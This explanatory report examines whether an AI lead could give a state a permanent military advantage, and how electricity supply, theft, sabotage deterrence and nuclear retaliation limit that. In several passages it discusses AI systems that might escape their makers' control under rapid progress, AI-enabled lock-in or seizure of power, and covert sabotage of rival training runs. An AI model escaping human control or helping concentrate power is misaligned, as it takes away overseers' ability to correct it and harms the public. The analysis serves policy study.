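# Whether AI-enabled military advantage can become permanent, and how energy supply limits it

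## What a permanent military advantage would be, and how AI depends on electricity

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, steer drones, break into computer networks and plan operations. Strategists disagree about how much this will change the ranking of states. Some expect the state with the best AI to win its wars and then stay the strongest permanently. Others expect any lead to shrink as rivals copy or steal the technology or band together against the leader, or to stall for lack of electricity, because the computers that run AI use a lot of it.

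Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted published statements by experts and found a similar split. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine think that the first actor to build AI far beyond human ability gains overwhelming power over everyone else, and may be able to keep it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine think that AI will take over much of the work people do now without giving any one army a weapon that prevails over all others. (A further group expects people to lose control of such systems altogether, in which case no state would hold the advantage.)

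Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote that states with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would have "complete dominance" over states without it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote him in *The Manhattan Trap* because they think the whole case for racing to build such AI depends on that assumption. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo summarizes the opposite view before arguing against it. On that view, AI will spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and theft among many projects, and coalitions will form against whoever is ahead.

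### Three claims that need separating

People on both sides tend to conflate the claims that AI gives an advantage in battle, that this advantage is decisive, and that it is permanent. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

Suppose one army's software picks enemy guns out of satellite pictures in a minute, while the other army's analysts need an hour. The faster army has an advantage in battle that will probably save lives on its side, but it may still lose the war. Mateusz, in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and, on his reading, failed each time to get the government it wanted. Iraq is arguable, since American forces did remove Saddam Hussein, but being much stronger still doesn't guarantee that a country can dictate the outcome.

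A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he said the leader must have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, identifies the early Cold War as the nearest historical example. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. No president ordered one, and Soviet bombers and missiles then ended that opportunity. The American lead was temporary, and it is doubtful that it was ever large enough to be decisive.

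A permanent advantage is a military lead that lasts indefinitely because rivals cannot close it by imitation, countermeasures, alliance or sabotage. History offers no example, but a hypothetical one is a state that uses its lead to shut down every foreign AI programme, keeps inspectors in every large computing site worldwide, and detects and stops each attempt to start again. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described the general form of this as a "singleton", a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He thought that an agency with a large enough technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and that the resulting order "might be perpetually stable".

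Bostrom's "might" depends on a demanding condition, that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies are good enough to prevent challenges from inside as well. Amadori and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the dominance doctrine, since whoever controls the AI system could use it to overthrow the government that paid for it. That government might therefore lose its advantage to people at home even if no foreign rival could catch up.

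An advantage can also be permanent without being decisive. A state could always have slightly better targeting than its rivals and still never be able to coerce those that have nuclear weapons.

Some later definitions blur this. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Including political will is sensible, because a weapon that no government would use is a poor basis for domination, as the preventive-war episode suggests. But a holder who can stop all rival research for good has a lasting lead by definition. Pimpale's wording therefore assumes the most disputed step, that a winner could keep suppressing its rivals for decades. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a different and very strict test, requiring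 effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. If even one missile submarine survived an attack, the advantage would fail this test. Katzke and Futerman likewise hold that AI gives a decisive advantage only if it undermines second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack.

Much policy depends on which claim is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the states that lose the race would not be dominated and might eventually catch up. Losing would then be harmful but recoverable, so states would have a much weaker reason to accept large risks to move faster.

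American officials speak of dominance without making clear which of the claims they mean. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, as the current administration calls the US Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". He cites an executive order that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives as an example of the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a temporary advantage in speed turns into a permanent position. Hegseth's detailed instructions fit that belief badly and would make more sense coming from someone who thinks the lead can be lost. He calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and asks for updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt.

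### What armies want AI for

Armies collect more pictures, intercepted messages and radar tracks than their staffs can review. AI systems sort this material and propose targets, which a person then approves or rejects. *The Grid is the Arsenal* (Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude and Palantir's Maven system for such work in the 2026 war with Iran. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that commanders will rely on these judgements because the software is faster than any officer, and warns that human approval could become a reflexive click of "accept".

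Drones are cheap, and onboard AI can keep them steering and searching after a jammer has cut their radio link. The Pentagon's strategy includes Swarm Forge, a project that pairs elite units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with and against such systems. In cyber operations, AI searches an enemy's software for flaws and exploits them, potentially faster and more cheaply than human hackers can. In planning and logistics, it compares courses of action, runs simulated battles, and works out where fuel, ammunition and spare parts have to go. Another Pentagon project, Agent Network, is meant to cover everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

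In weapons research, the Pentagon's plans are ambitious in speed but fairly modest in kind. Its Open Arsenal project aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Writers in the dominance camp expect far more. Amadori and colleagues' list of their expectations includes missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, tightly coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and automated factories that multiply a country's output of arms.

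The case for a decisive or permanent advantage depends heavily on this last use. Better targeting helps to win battles, but dictating terms to a nuclear power would take something closer to a working shield against its missiles. Pimpale records the sceptics' reply that building a wonder weapon takes more than intelligence. It also requires physical experiments, power and materials, and the weapon must then be fitted into an existing army, where it may not work as intended. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues more generally that AI's effect on the balance of power will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. He also thinks that AI could speed up the proliferation of weapons, in which case the same tools that put one state ahead would help others to follow.

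### Training, inference and edge computing

Most of these uses rely on a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers that turns an input (a picture, a question) into an output (a label, an answer). Developers train the model by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers. This takes compute, meaning both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

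Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A single answer uses little electricity, but an army that puts every drone feed and intercepted call through a model, day and night, needs a great many answers, so it keeps using electricity for AI after training ends.

Inference can happen in a distant data centre or close to the fighting. Edge computing means running AI on or near the drone, vehicle or command post that uses it. It avoids the delay of a long connection and keeps working when an enemy jams that connection, but it requires a smaller model because a drone can carry only a small chip and a battery. If an attack blacked out a country's data centres, training and every service that depended on those centres would stop, while drones with their own models would keep flying as their software slowly went out of date.

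### From power plant to weapon

An AI system's target suggestion depends on a chain of physical infrastructure that starts at a power plant. High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from the plant across the country, and a grid connection, with transformers that lower the voltage, delivers it to a data centre. Most of that electricity runs the chips, and the rest runs the cooling. The chips train the model and later run it, and a network carries the result to a screen in a command post. For edge computing, engineers copy the trained model onto the weapon itself, which then needs its own battery or generator.

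The first links in this chain take the longest to build. Bazilian and Matisek report that in the United States, transmission lines often take a decade to permit and build, and new power plants wait around five years for permission to connect to the grid. More than 2.6 terawatts of proposed generating capacity is waiting to connect, over twice the capacity of the country's existing plants. Developers abandon many such proposals, so the total is a better guide to congestion than to future supply. The five-year figure comes from a trade association that campaigns for faster permits. Local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of data-centre projects. Microelectronics factories also take years to plan and build, and they need large amounts of electricity.

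At the other end of the chain, developers release new models every few months, and Hegseth wants each one in service within 30 days. The physical parts of the chain therefore change more slowly than the software, which can help or hurt the leader. A state with the best models but too little power cannot fix the shortage in a year or two unless it generates electricity on site, so electricity may limit its growth. For a leader with enough power, that supply may be the part of the lead that lasts, because a thief can copy a model in an afternoon but cannot copy a transmission line that way.

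Some in the dominance camp expect AI itself to loosen the electricity constraint. Amadori and colleagues describe the argument that once AI does most AI research, it can also speed up the design and production of faster, more efficient chips, so that each unit of electricity provides more computing. Such chips would help, but they would not shorten the permit process for a power line, and rivals who obtained the same chips would also gain.

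Armed forces have limited control over this because they rely heavily on commercial AI. Hegseth's strategy depends on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in the sector. An electricity shortage for those companies is therefore also a shortage for the military. Bazilian and Matisek say that data centres in Virginia and Arizona now compete for electricity with weapons factories. They want Washington to treat grid expansion as a matter of national security.

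### Power and energy

Electricity figures come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Power is the rate of use, which engineers measure in watts; energy is the amount used over time, in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt without pause through the 8,760 hours of a year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

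A one-gigawatt data centre with an average draw of 70 per cent of that would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours a year, but the grid would still need to deliver the full gigawatt at the busiest moment. A country can therefore generate plenty of energy over the year and still have no spare power on a hot afternoon in the district where the data centre stands. The distinction between energy and power also matters for a drone, because its battery stores a fixed amount of energy and the more power the chip draws, the shorter the flight.

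### What anyone could know about permanence

No one has observed a permanent military advantage based on AI, and most of the available evidence concerns narrower questions. Recent wars provide evidence about the use of AI to gain an advantage in battle. Combat models and wargames estimate the effects of better AI, under assumptions their designers choose. Electricity data show how fast a leader could expand, and attacks on cables, grids and computing sites show how an enemy might stop that expansion. Only the history of earlier military leads is direct evidence of how long such leads last, but none of them involved AI of the present kind, so judging whether an AI advantage could be permanent also requires theory.

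Permanence is also hard to test, because however long a lead has lasted, a rival could still catch up and disprove it. Researchers can examine whether the usual ways rivals close a gap, such as imitation, countermeasures, alliances and sabotage, would all fail against a leader in AI, since any one of them succeeding would end the lead.

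## How a lead in AI could grow, in theory, and how rivals could respond

In theory, a leader in AI could overcome imitation, countermeasures, alliances and sabotage by getting so far ahead that its rivals cannot resist, and then preventing them from trying again. Several authors have described how this could happen. They agree on most of the steps but disagree about how large the initial lead must be and what the winner should do with it.

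### From faster research to a lasting lead

A lead in AI could grow if AI systems did the work of AI researchers. Each generation of systems would design a better one, and a country's progress would no longer depend on how many talented people it could hire. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this process an "intelligence recursion" once it runs entirely without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would equal the labour of a million researchers. In their cautious case, AI progress speeds up tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. Progress could plausibly speed up much less than research labour grows, because researchers have to wait for their experiments, and AI experiments take chips and electricity.

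The leader would then use the same systems for weapons research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Before the US Navy had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, the science of detecting them would be fifty years beyond the level that planners expected at the end of the boats' service. They offer the scenario as an illustration and avoid forecasts. They also think that, so far, either AI is not capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody has found the right way to use it.

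Many versions of the argument include an industrial step, because the weapons still have to be built. In this step, automated factories produce robots and more factories. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In the last step, the leader uses threats or force to end all other AI programmes.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that argues against Bostrom, summarizes his reasons why an AI project might pull ahead when human organisations usually fail to. Large organisations lose efficiency because their members pursue their own interests, and they lose secrets because some members are disloyal. Copies of one AI system could all share one goal, so a project made of them could grow without these problems. A rival that discovered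 the leader's method would still need time to adopt it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead could be decisive, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He thinks that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in its affairs.

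Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, hoped that a coalition of democracies could take the lead in AI and turn its superiority into a "durable advantage". He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthropic similarly predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Measurements of the gap between today's models can test that prediction.

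Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the prospect as a danger. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence too and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. They think the first state to gain such an advantage might keep it for years or indefinitely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of talk about an AI race, lists the claim that a leader can hold its lead indefinitely as a separate assumption, one he finds plausible. The claim needs its own defence because AI could speed up research enormously in every country without changing how they rank.

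### A follower four months behind

A simple model shows what must be true for the capability gap between a leader and a follower to grow. Suppose two countries' AI capabilities follow the same path, with the follower always four months behind. If the leader's capability at month t is A(t), the follower's is A(t − 4). Capability is left loosely defined on purpose, as something like the amount of useful research a country's AI can do in a day.

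If capability doubles every four months, then A(t) = 2^(t/4), with t in months. After five years the leader's AI is 32,768 times as capable as at the start, but a follower four months behind has stayed at half the leader's capability throughout.

Growth is hyperbolic if the growth rate itself rises in step with capability, as it might when better AI does the research. The equation is dA/dt = A², and its solution is A(t) = 1/(T − t), where T is the month at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The ratio between leader and follower is

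(T − t + 4) / (T − t) = 1 + 4/(T − t).

Growth can also slow as A approaches a ceiling K. A common formula for this is A = K/(1 + 2^(−s/4)), where s is the number of months since the leader reached half of K.

| Kind of growth | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 2 at all times |
| Hyperbolic | 1.1 at 36 months before T, 2 at 4 months, 5 at 1 month |
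| Towards a shared ceiling | Almost 2 early on, 1.5 when the leader is halfway, 1.1 a year later, 1.02 after two years |

The follower reaches any given level four months after the leader in every row. The rows differ in how much further the leader has got by then. The leader pulls away only if each doubling comes faster than the last for long enough to matter. If the doublings slow down, the follower closes the relative gap even without a ceiling.

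The hyperbolic formula can't hold all the way to T, because nothing becomes infinitely capable. The argument for permanence works only if the acceleration stops after the leader has gained enough to disarm its rivals. Electricity supply may set the limit. A population of AI researchers cannot double every week if the power plants that feed it take years to build, though better chips and algorithms would get more research out of each unit of electricity. The limit may also differ between the United States and China. If the leader runs short of power at 100 units of capability, a follower that can reach 150 will overtake it. How close each country is to its limit has to be judged from electricity data.

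Measurements of AI progress do not yet show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Amadori and colleagues cite its earlier estimate that this length doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated about four months, using a stricter success rate. Doubling times shrink under hyperbolic growth, but a single change from slow to fast exponential growth would look much the same. Developers were also buying far more chips in those years, so the faster pace does not show that AI systems have begun to speed up their own development. METR considers its figures unreliable for tasks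 longer than 16 hours, which makes it hard to settle the question with the newest models.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also win through economic size, without attacking anyone. At present a country that wants more workers has to wait for people to grow up. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, it could spend its output on building workers, who would produce more output. Tom Davidson examined what this would do to the ranking of states in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He describes a country's output as

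Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets the speed. This is the hyperbolic curve again, with T = 1/(kY₀), so a bigger economy reaches its T sooner. Starting smaller is equivalent to starting later.

If two economies both double their output about every 30 years, as in recent history, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times as big. Under Davidson's equation, the gap widens. If one trading bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and another with 40 per cent, and they don't trade with each other, the smaller bloc's output has only tripled by the time the larger bloc's reaches infinity in the formula.

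Trade makes the condition stricter. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off from trade, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

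All this requires output to double every couple of years, which is far outside historical experience, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a commentary on the OpenAI paper of the same name, reports a higher estimate from economic modelling, that human-level AI could double global productivity in three years if it needed only 2,500 times the computing of today's largest training runs. Unless efficiency improved, that much computing would also take 2,500 times the electricity.

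Davidson's own main doubt is that the leader's technology may spread to rivals. They can copy what the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. He points out that OpenAI made similar systems easier for others to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing that longer computation gave better answers. Physical goods are even harder to protect, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

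The location of factories also matters, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would want to sell their AI to foreign manufacturers. A German manufacturer, for instance, could then use its existing plant to build advanced robots in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up revenue, and the customer might buy from a Chinese supplier instead. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

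A bloc that outgrows its rivals could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Potential members may expect this and refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Forethought's essay treats energy as a limit, but also as something a state could gain by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that controlled the solar system's resources would no longer be limited by a shortage on Earth. But others could go to space too. Davidson thinks that unless the largest economy could seize a more than proportional share of those resources, expanding into space would help a dominant country stay dominant but wouldn't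 make it dominant.

### Keeping power after winning

Past empires depended on officials, soldiers and taxpayers, any of whom might stop cooperating, and on rulers who eventually died. According to arguments about lock-in, meaning an order that nobody can later change, AI could remove much of this dependence. Automated police would not tire of following orders, and AI systems could keep carrying out a ruler's instructions after his death. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Forethought's essay describes a small group that seizes the American government, replaces its staff with obedient AI and then blocks the trade through which technology would spread. The competing companies and democratic values that otherwise make a blockade unlikely would then have little influence, so diffusion would be less likely to end the group's lead.

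The lock-in argument, like Bostrom's point about efficiency, assumes that AI systems remain loyal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they would if AI improved very rapidly. A state holds a decisive advantage only while it controls its systems, and the faster those systems change, the less time their makers have to test them. Progress fast enough to let one state defeat every rival could therefore leave no human government in charge.

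*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven conditions an American national project would have to meet to gain unilateral control. It would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid war, get past any limits in hardware or software, keep control of its systems, turn better AI into a decisive advantage and prevent a seizure of power at home. The paper gives no probabilities, but a project could be likely to meet each condition and still be unlikely to meet them all. For example, if it had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. The conditions are surely related, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

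### Small leads and stolen models

A lead in AI may not bring much power if the follower is close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. They accept that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but they see no reason why a one-level lead should ever be enough. In the two-country model, if each level is a doubling, a follower four months behind on the exponential path is always one level behind. On the hyperbolic path, the leader gets 15 levels ahead only about five minutes before T, when the formula should not be taken seriously.

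A defender of the permanence argument can reply that some technologies work as thresholds, since a state with a reliable missile shield does not need a second one. The leader would then have four months of sole possession in which to design, build and deploy the shield and disarm its rivals. Wu notes that physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, and argues that rivals need less time to find a way of resisting than the leader needs to achieve domination. AI might shorten both periods. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose historical work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. On that view, strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, so a lead in software would become decisive only as fast as factories could use it.

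The required lead is so large mainly because a rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence is more important than its economic or conventional military effects.

Rivals can also shorten the lag by stealing a model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces. One widely used scale of computer security has five levels, and only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and thought quick fixes over a few months were very unlikely to raise them to four or five. A rival can also send a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In the two-country model, a successful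 theft cuts the lag from four months to almost nothing.

A rival that steals the leader's model may still fall behind again, because it has to run the model and needs its own researchers, chips and electricity to improve it. If AI systems do most of the research, the stolen model can also do research for the rival, and the side that can run more copies will progress faster. A leader with much more computing capacity and electricity could have its model stolen every year and still be ahead most of the time, but each theft would end the sole possession that a decisive advantage requires.

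### Striking first, and deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it can. Laird explains this with two cases from the OpenAI paper. If AI brings gradual benefits, the weaker state loses more from a war than from being somewhat behind. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, the weaker state must attack before the opportunity closes or accept permanent inferiority. Exponential growth resembles the gradual case, and hyperbolic growth resembles the abrupt one. On the hyperbolic path, the follower would also get little warning and would have to attack based on a forecast, since the ratio is still 1.1 three years before T and later rises from 2 to 5 in three months.

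The United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, so these episodes are better evidence that governments are tempted to attack than that they will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that AI projects may be more tempting targets, because a rival could attack a few data centres with hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the war would stay limited. They add that better secrecy would stop rivals from keeping pace through spying but give them more reason to bomb the leader's project.

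Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger to create stability. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power can attack another without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state does not try to gain a strategic monopoly through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a policy and as a description of the current relationship between the great powers.

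The proposal lists increasingly severe actions, starting with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. Attackers can hide this sabotage because training often goes wrong by itself. States could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, to physical attacks on the same targets, and finally to wider hostilities.

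The paper argues that a leader in AI could not protect itself well. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and enemies could sabotage the site during construction.

To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They would also discourage states from fortifying data centres, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that might have tempted a superpower to strike first. MAIM thus depends on everyone remaining vulnerable, and it would no longer restrain a leader that made its computing immune to attack.

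Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow AI down at best. Saboteurs can now target huge clusters of chips in known places, but better algorithms and chips, and methods for training one model across many scattered sites, will eventually let developers do without such clusters. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly accept this, since they do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

A more damaging doubt is whether rivals could fairly easily use milder measures such as covert sabotage. If they couldn't, their only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very destructive cyberattacks in wartime, and that a well-funded AI project could use its own systems to find and fix security flaws. A rival left with only missiles might strike the wrong building because it had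 misread what was going on inside.

Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM needs projects secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, but not so secure that foreign states can no longer watch and sabotage them. A project could leave this narrow range simply by improving its defences. The threshold for an attack is also hard to define. An atomic test is unmistakable, but AI on an exponential path improves a little every week, so each government has to decide for itself when it would be too late to act. Deterrence fails if one of them doesn't realise that the others have set a threshold.

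Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are critics of MAIM, still think it deserves study as a way to gain time, especially if a rival were about to achieve dominance. Even temporary sabotage could prevent a permanent advantage, because repeated delays could keep the lead small until others caught up.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the main assumptions behind an AI race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these same assumptions make racing irrational, because a state would have to get past three dangers to win. First, rivals would have good reason to attack the project. Second, if the project survived, its developers would have to control a hastily built system that, by assumption, could defeat the armies of great powers. Third, if they did control it, a handful of people would have enough power to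 overthrow their own government.

They conclude that states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two states gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is better when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means when p is above one in nine, so a state needs very little trust in its rival for restraint to be the better choice.

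The result depends on giving the lone winner only 2 points. If winning alone were worth 9 points, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about how bad victory would be, and governments may judge this differently from scholars. A democracy may count the concentration of power at home as a disaster, while an autocrat, or an official who expects to be among the few in control, may count it as a benefit.

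Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint, but one of their own examples favours building superintelligence. Suppose American leaders believe that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China builds it first. If they consider both outcomes equally terrible, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman respond that restraint can be mutual, so the 20 per cent risk falls when China has reason to hold back too.

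Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with weaker assumptions, since they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage at all. In their revised table, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and its rival 0. They observe that racing no longer beats restraint against a rival that holds back. But racing never does worse, and it does better on average if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that threats or treaties can stop one that does.

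Both papers therefore depend on verification, the ability to check what the other side is doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because each government would suspect the other of secret work, although they suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it complies. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a state could hardly hide a superintelligence project, given its energy use, buildings and supply chains, and that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The American programme isn't so distinct, because the Pentagon relies on models that private companies develop largely for civilian customers. Foreign observers can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't infer from that what kind of model is being trained there.

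## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

No state can safely dictate terms on matters of survival to a rival that can still destroy its cities. This limits what a lead in AI can achieve, however large the lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the outcome of an AI race depends less on who wins than on whether the winner can escape nuclear retaliation.

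Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani take a similar view in their interview with Rodriguez, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, a dispute depends mainly on which side is willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war, and a state will usually risk more when its survival is at stake.

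Nuclear deterrence offers fairly narrow protection, though. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States itself and Russia would not have believed that the United States would risk its own cities over it. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with far better AI to win conflicts of this kind. If that state were China, the United States might still be able to defend its own territory but not to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A lead in AI could therefore change who controls a good part of the world without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

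To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would need to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, which is called a counterforce strike, and survive any retaliation. Two analysts think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence (interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks such a strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s, because a state with a large AI lead could build the necessary satellites, missiles and interceptors far more cheaply than anyone can now.

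### Finding every weapon at once

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying all the enemy's weapons in a first strike, by cutting the links leaders use to order a launch, or by shooting down the missiles the enemy fires back. Nuclear states have spread out their weapons to make a first strike fail. The United States has bombers, missiles in hardened silos and missiles on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker knows where the silos are but has to hit them almost exactly. The main difficulty with submarines and trucks is finding them.

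In peacetime, most of these weapons sit in known places. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* observes that the trucks are in their garrisons, the bombers on their airfields and most of the submarines in port. A surprise attack would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea, but it would also have to destroy everything else before the enemy could fire. A government that began to fear such an attack could keep more submarines and trucks on patrol, though this would cost money and wear the equipment out faster.

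Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining many faint signals from sources such as sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale thinks enough radar and laser satellites could occasionally expose submarines, which underwater drones could then follow. He accepts that the lasers need clear weather and that drones cannot yet operate well enough on their own.

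Winter-Levy doubts that such a network would work, because it would need an enormous number of drones, most drones have little endurance, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the enemy could destroy them. A submarine's owner can also deploy decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics, so progress in AI software would not be enough. Pimpale could answer that AI would do much of that engineering too.

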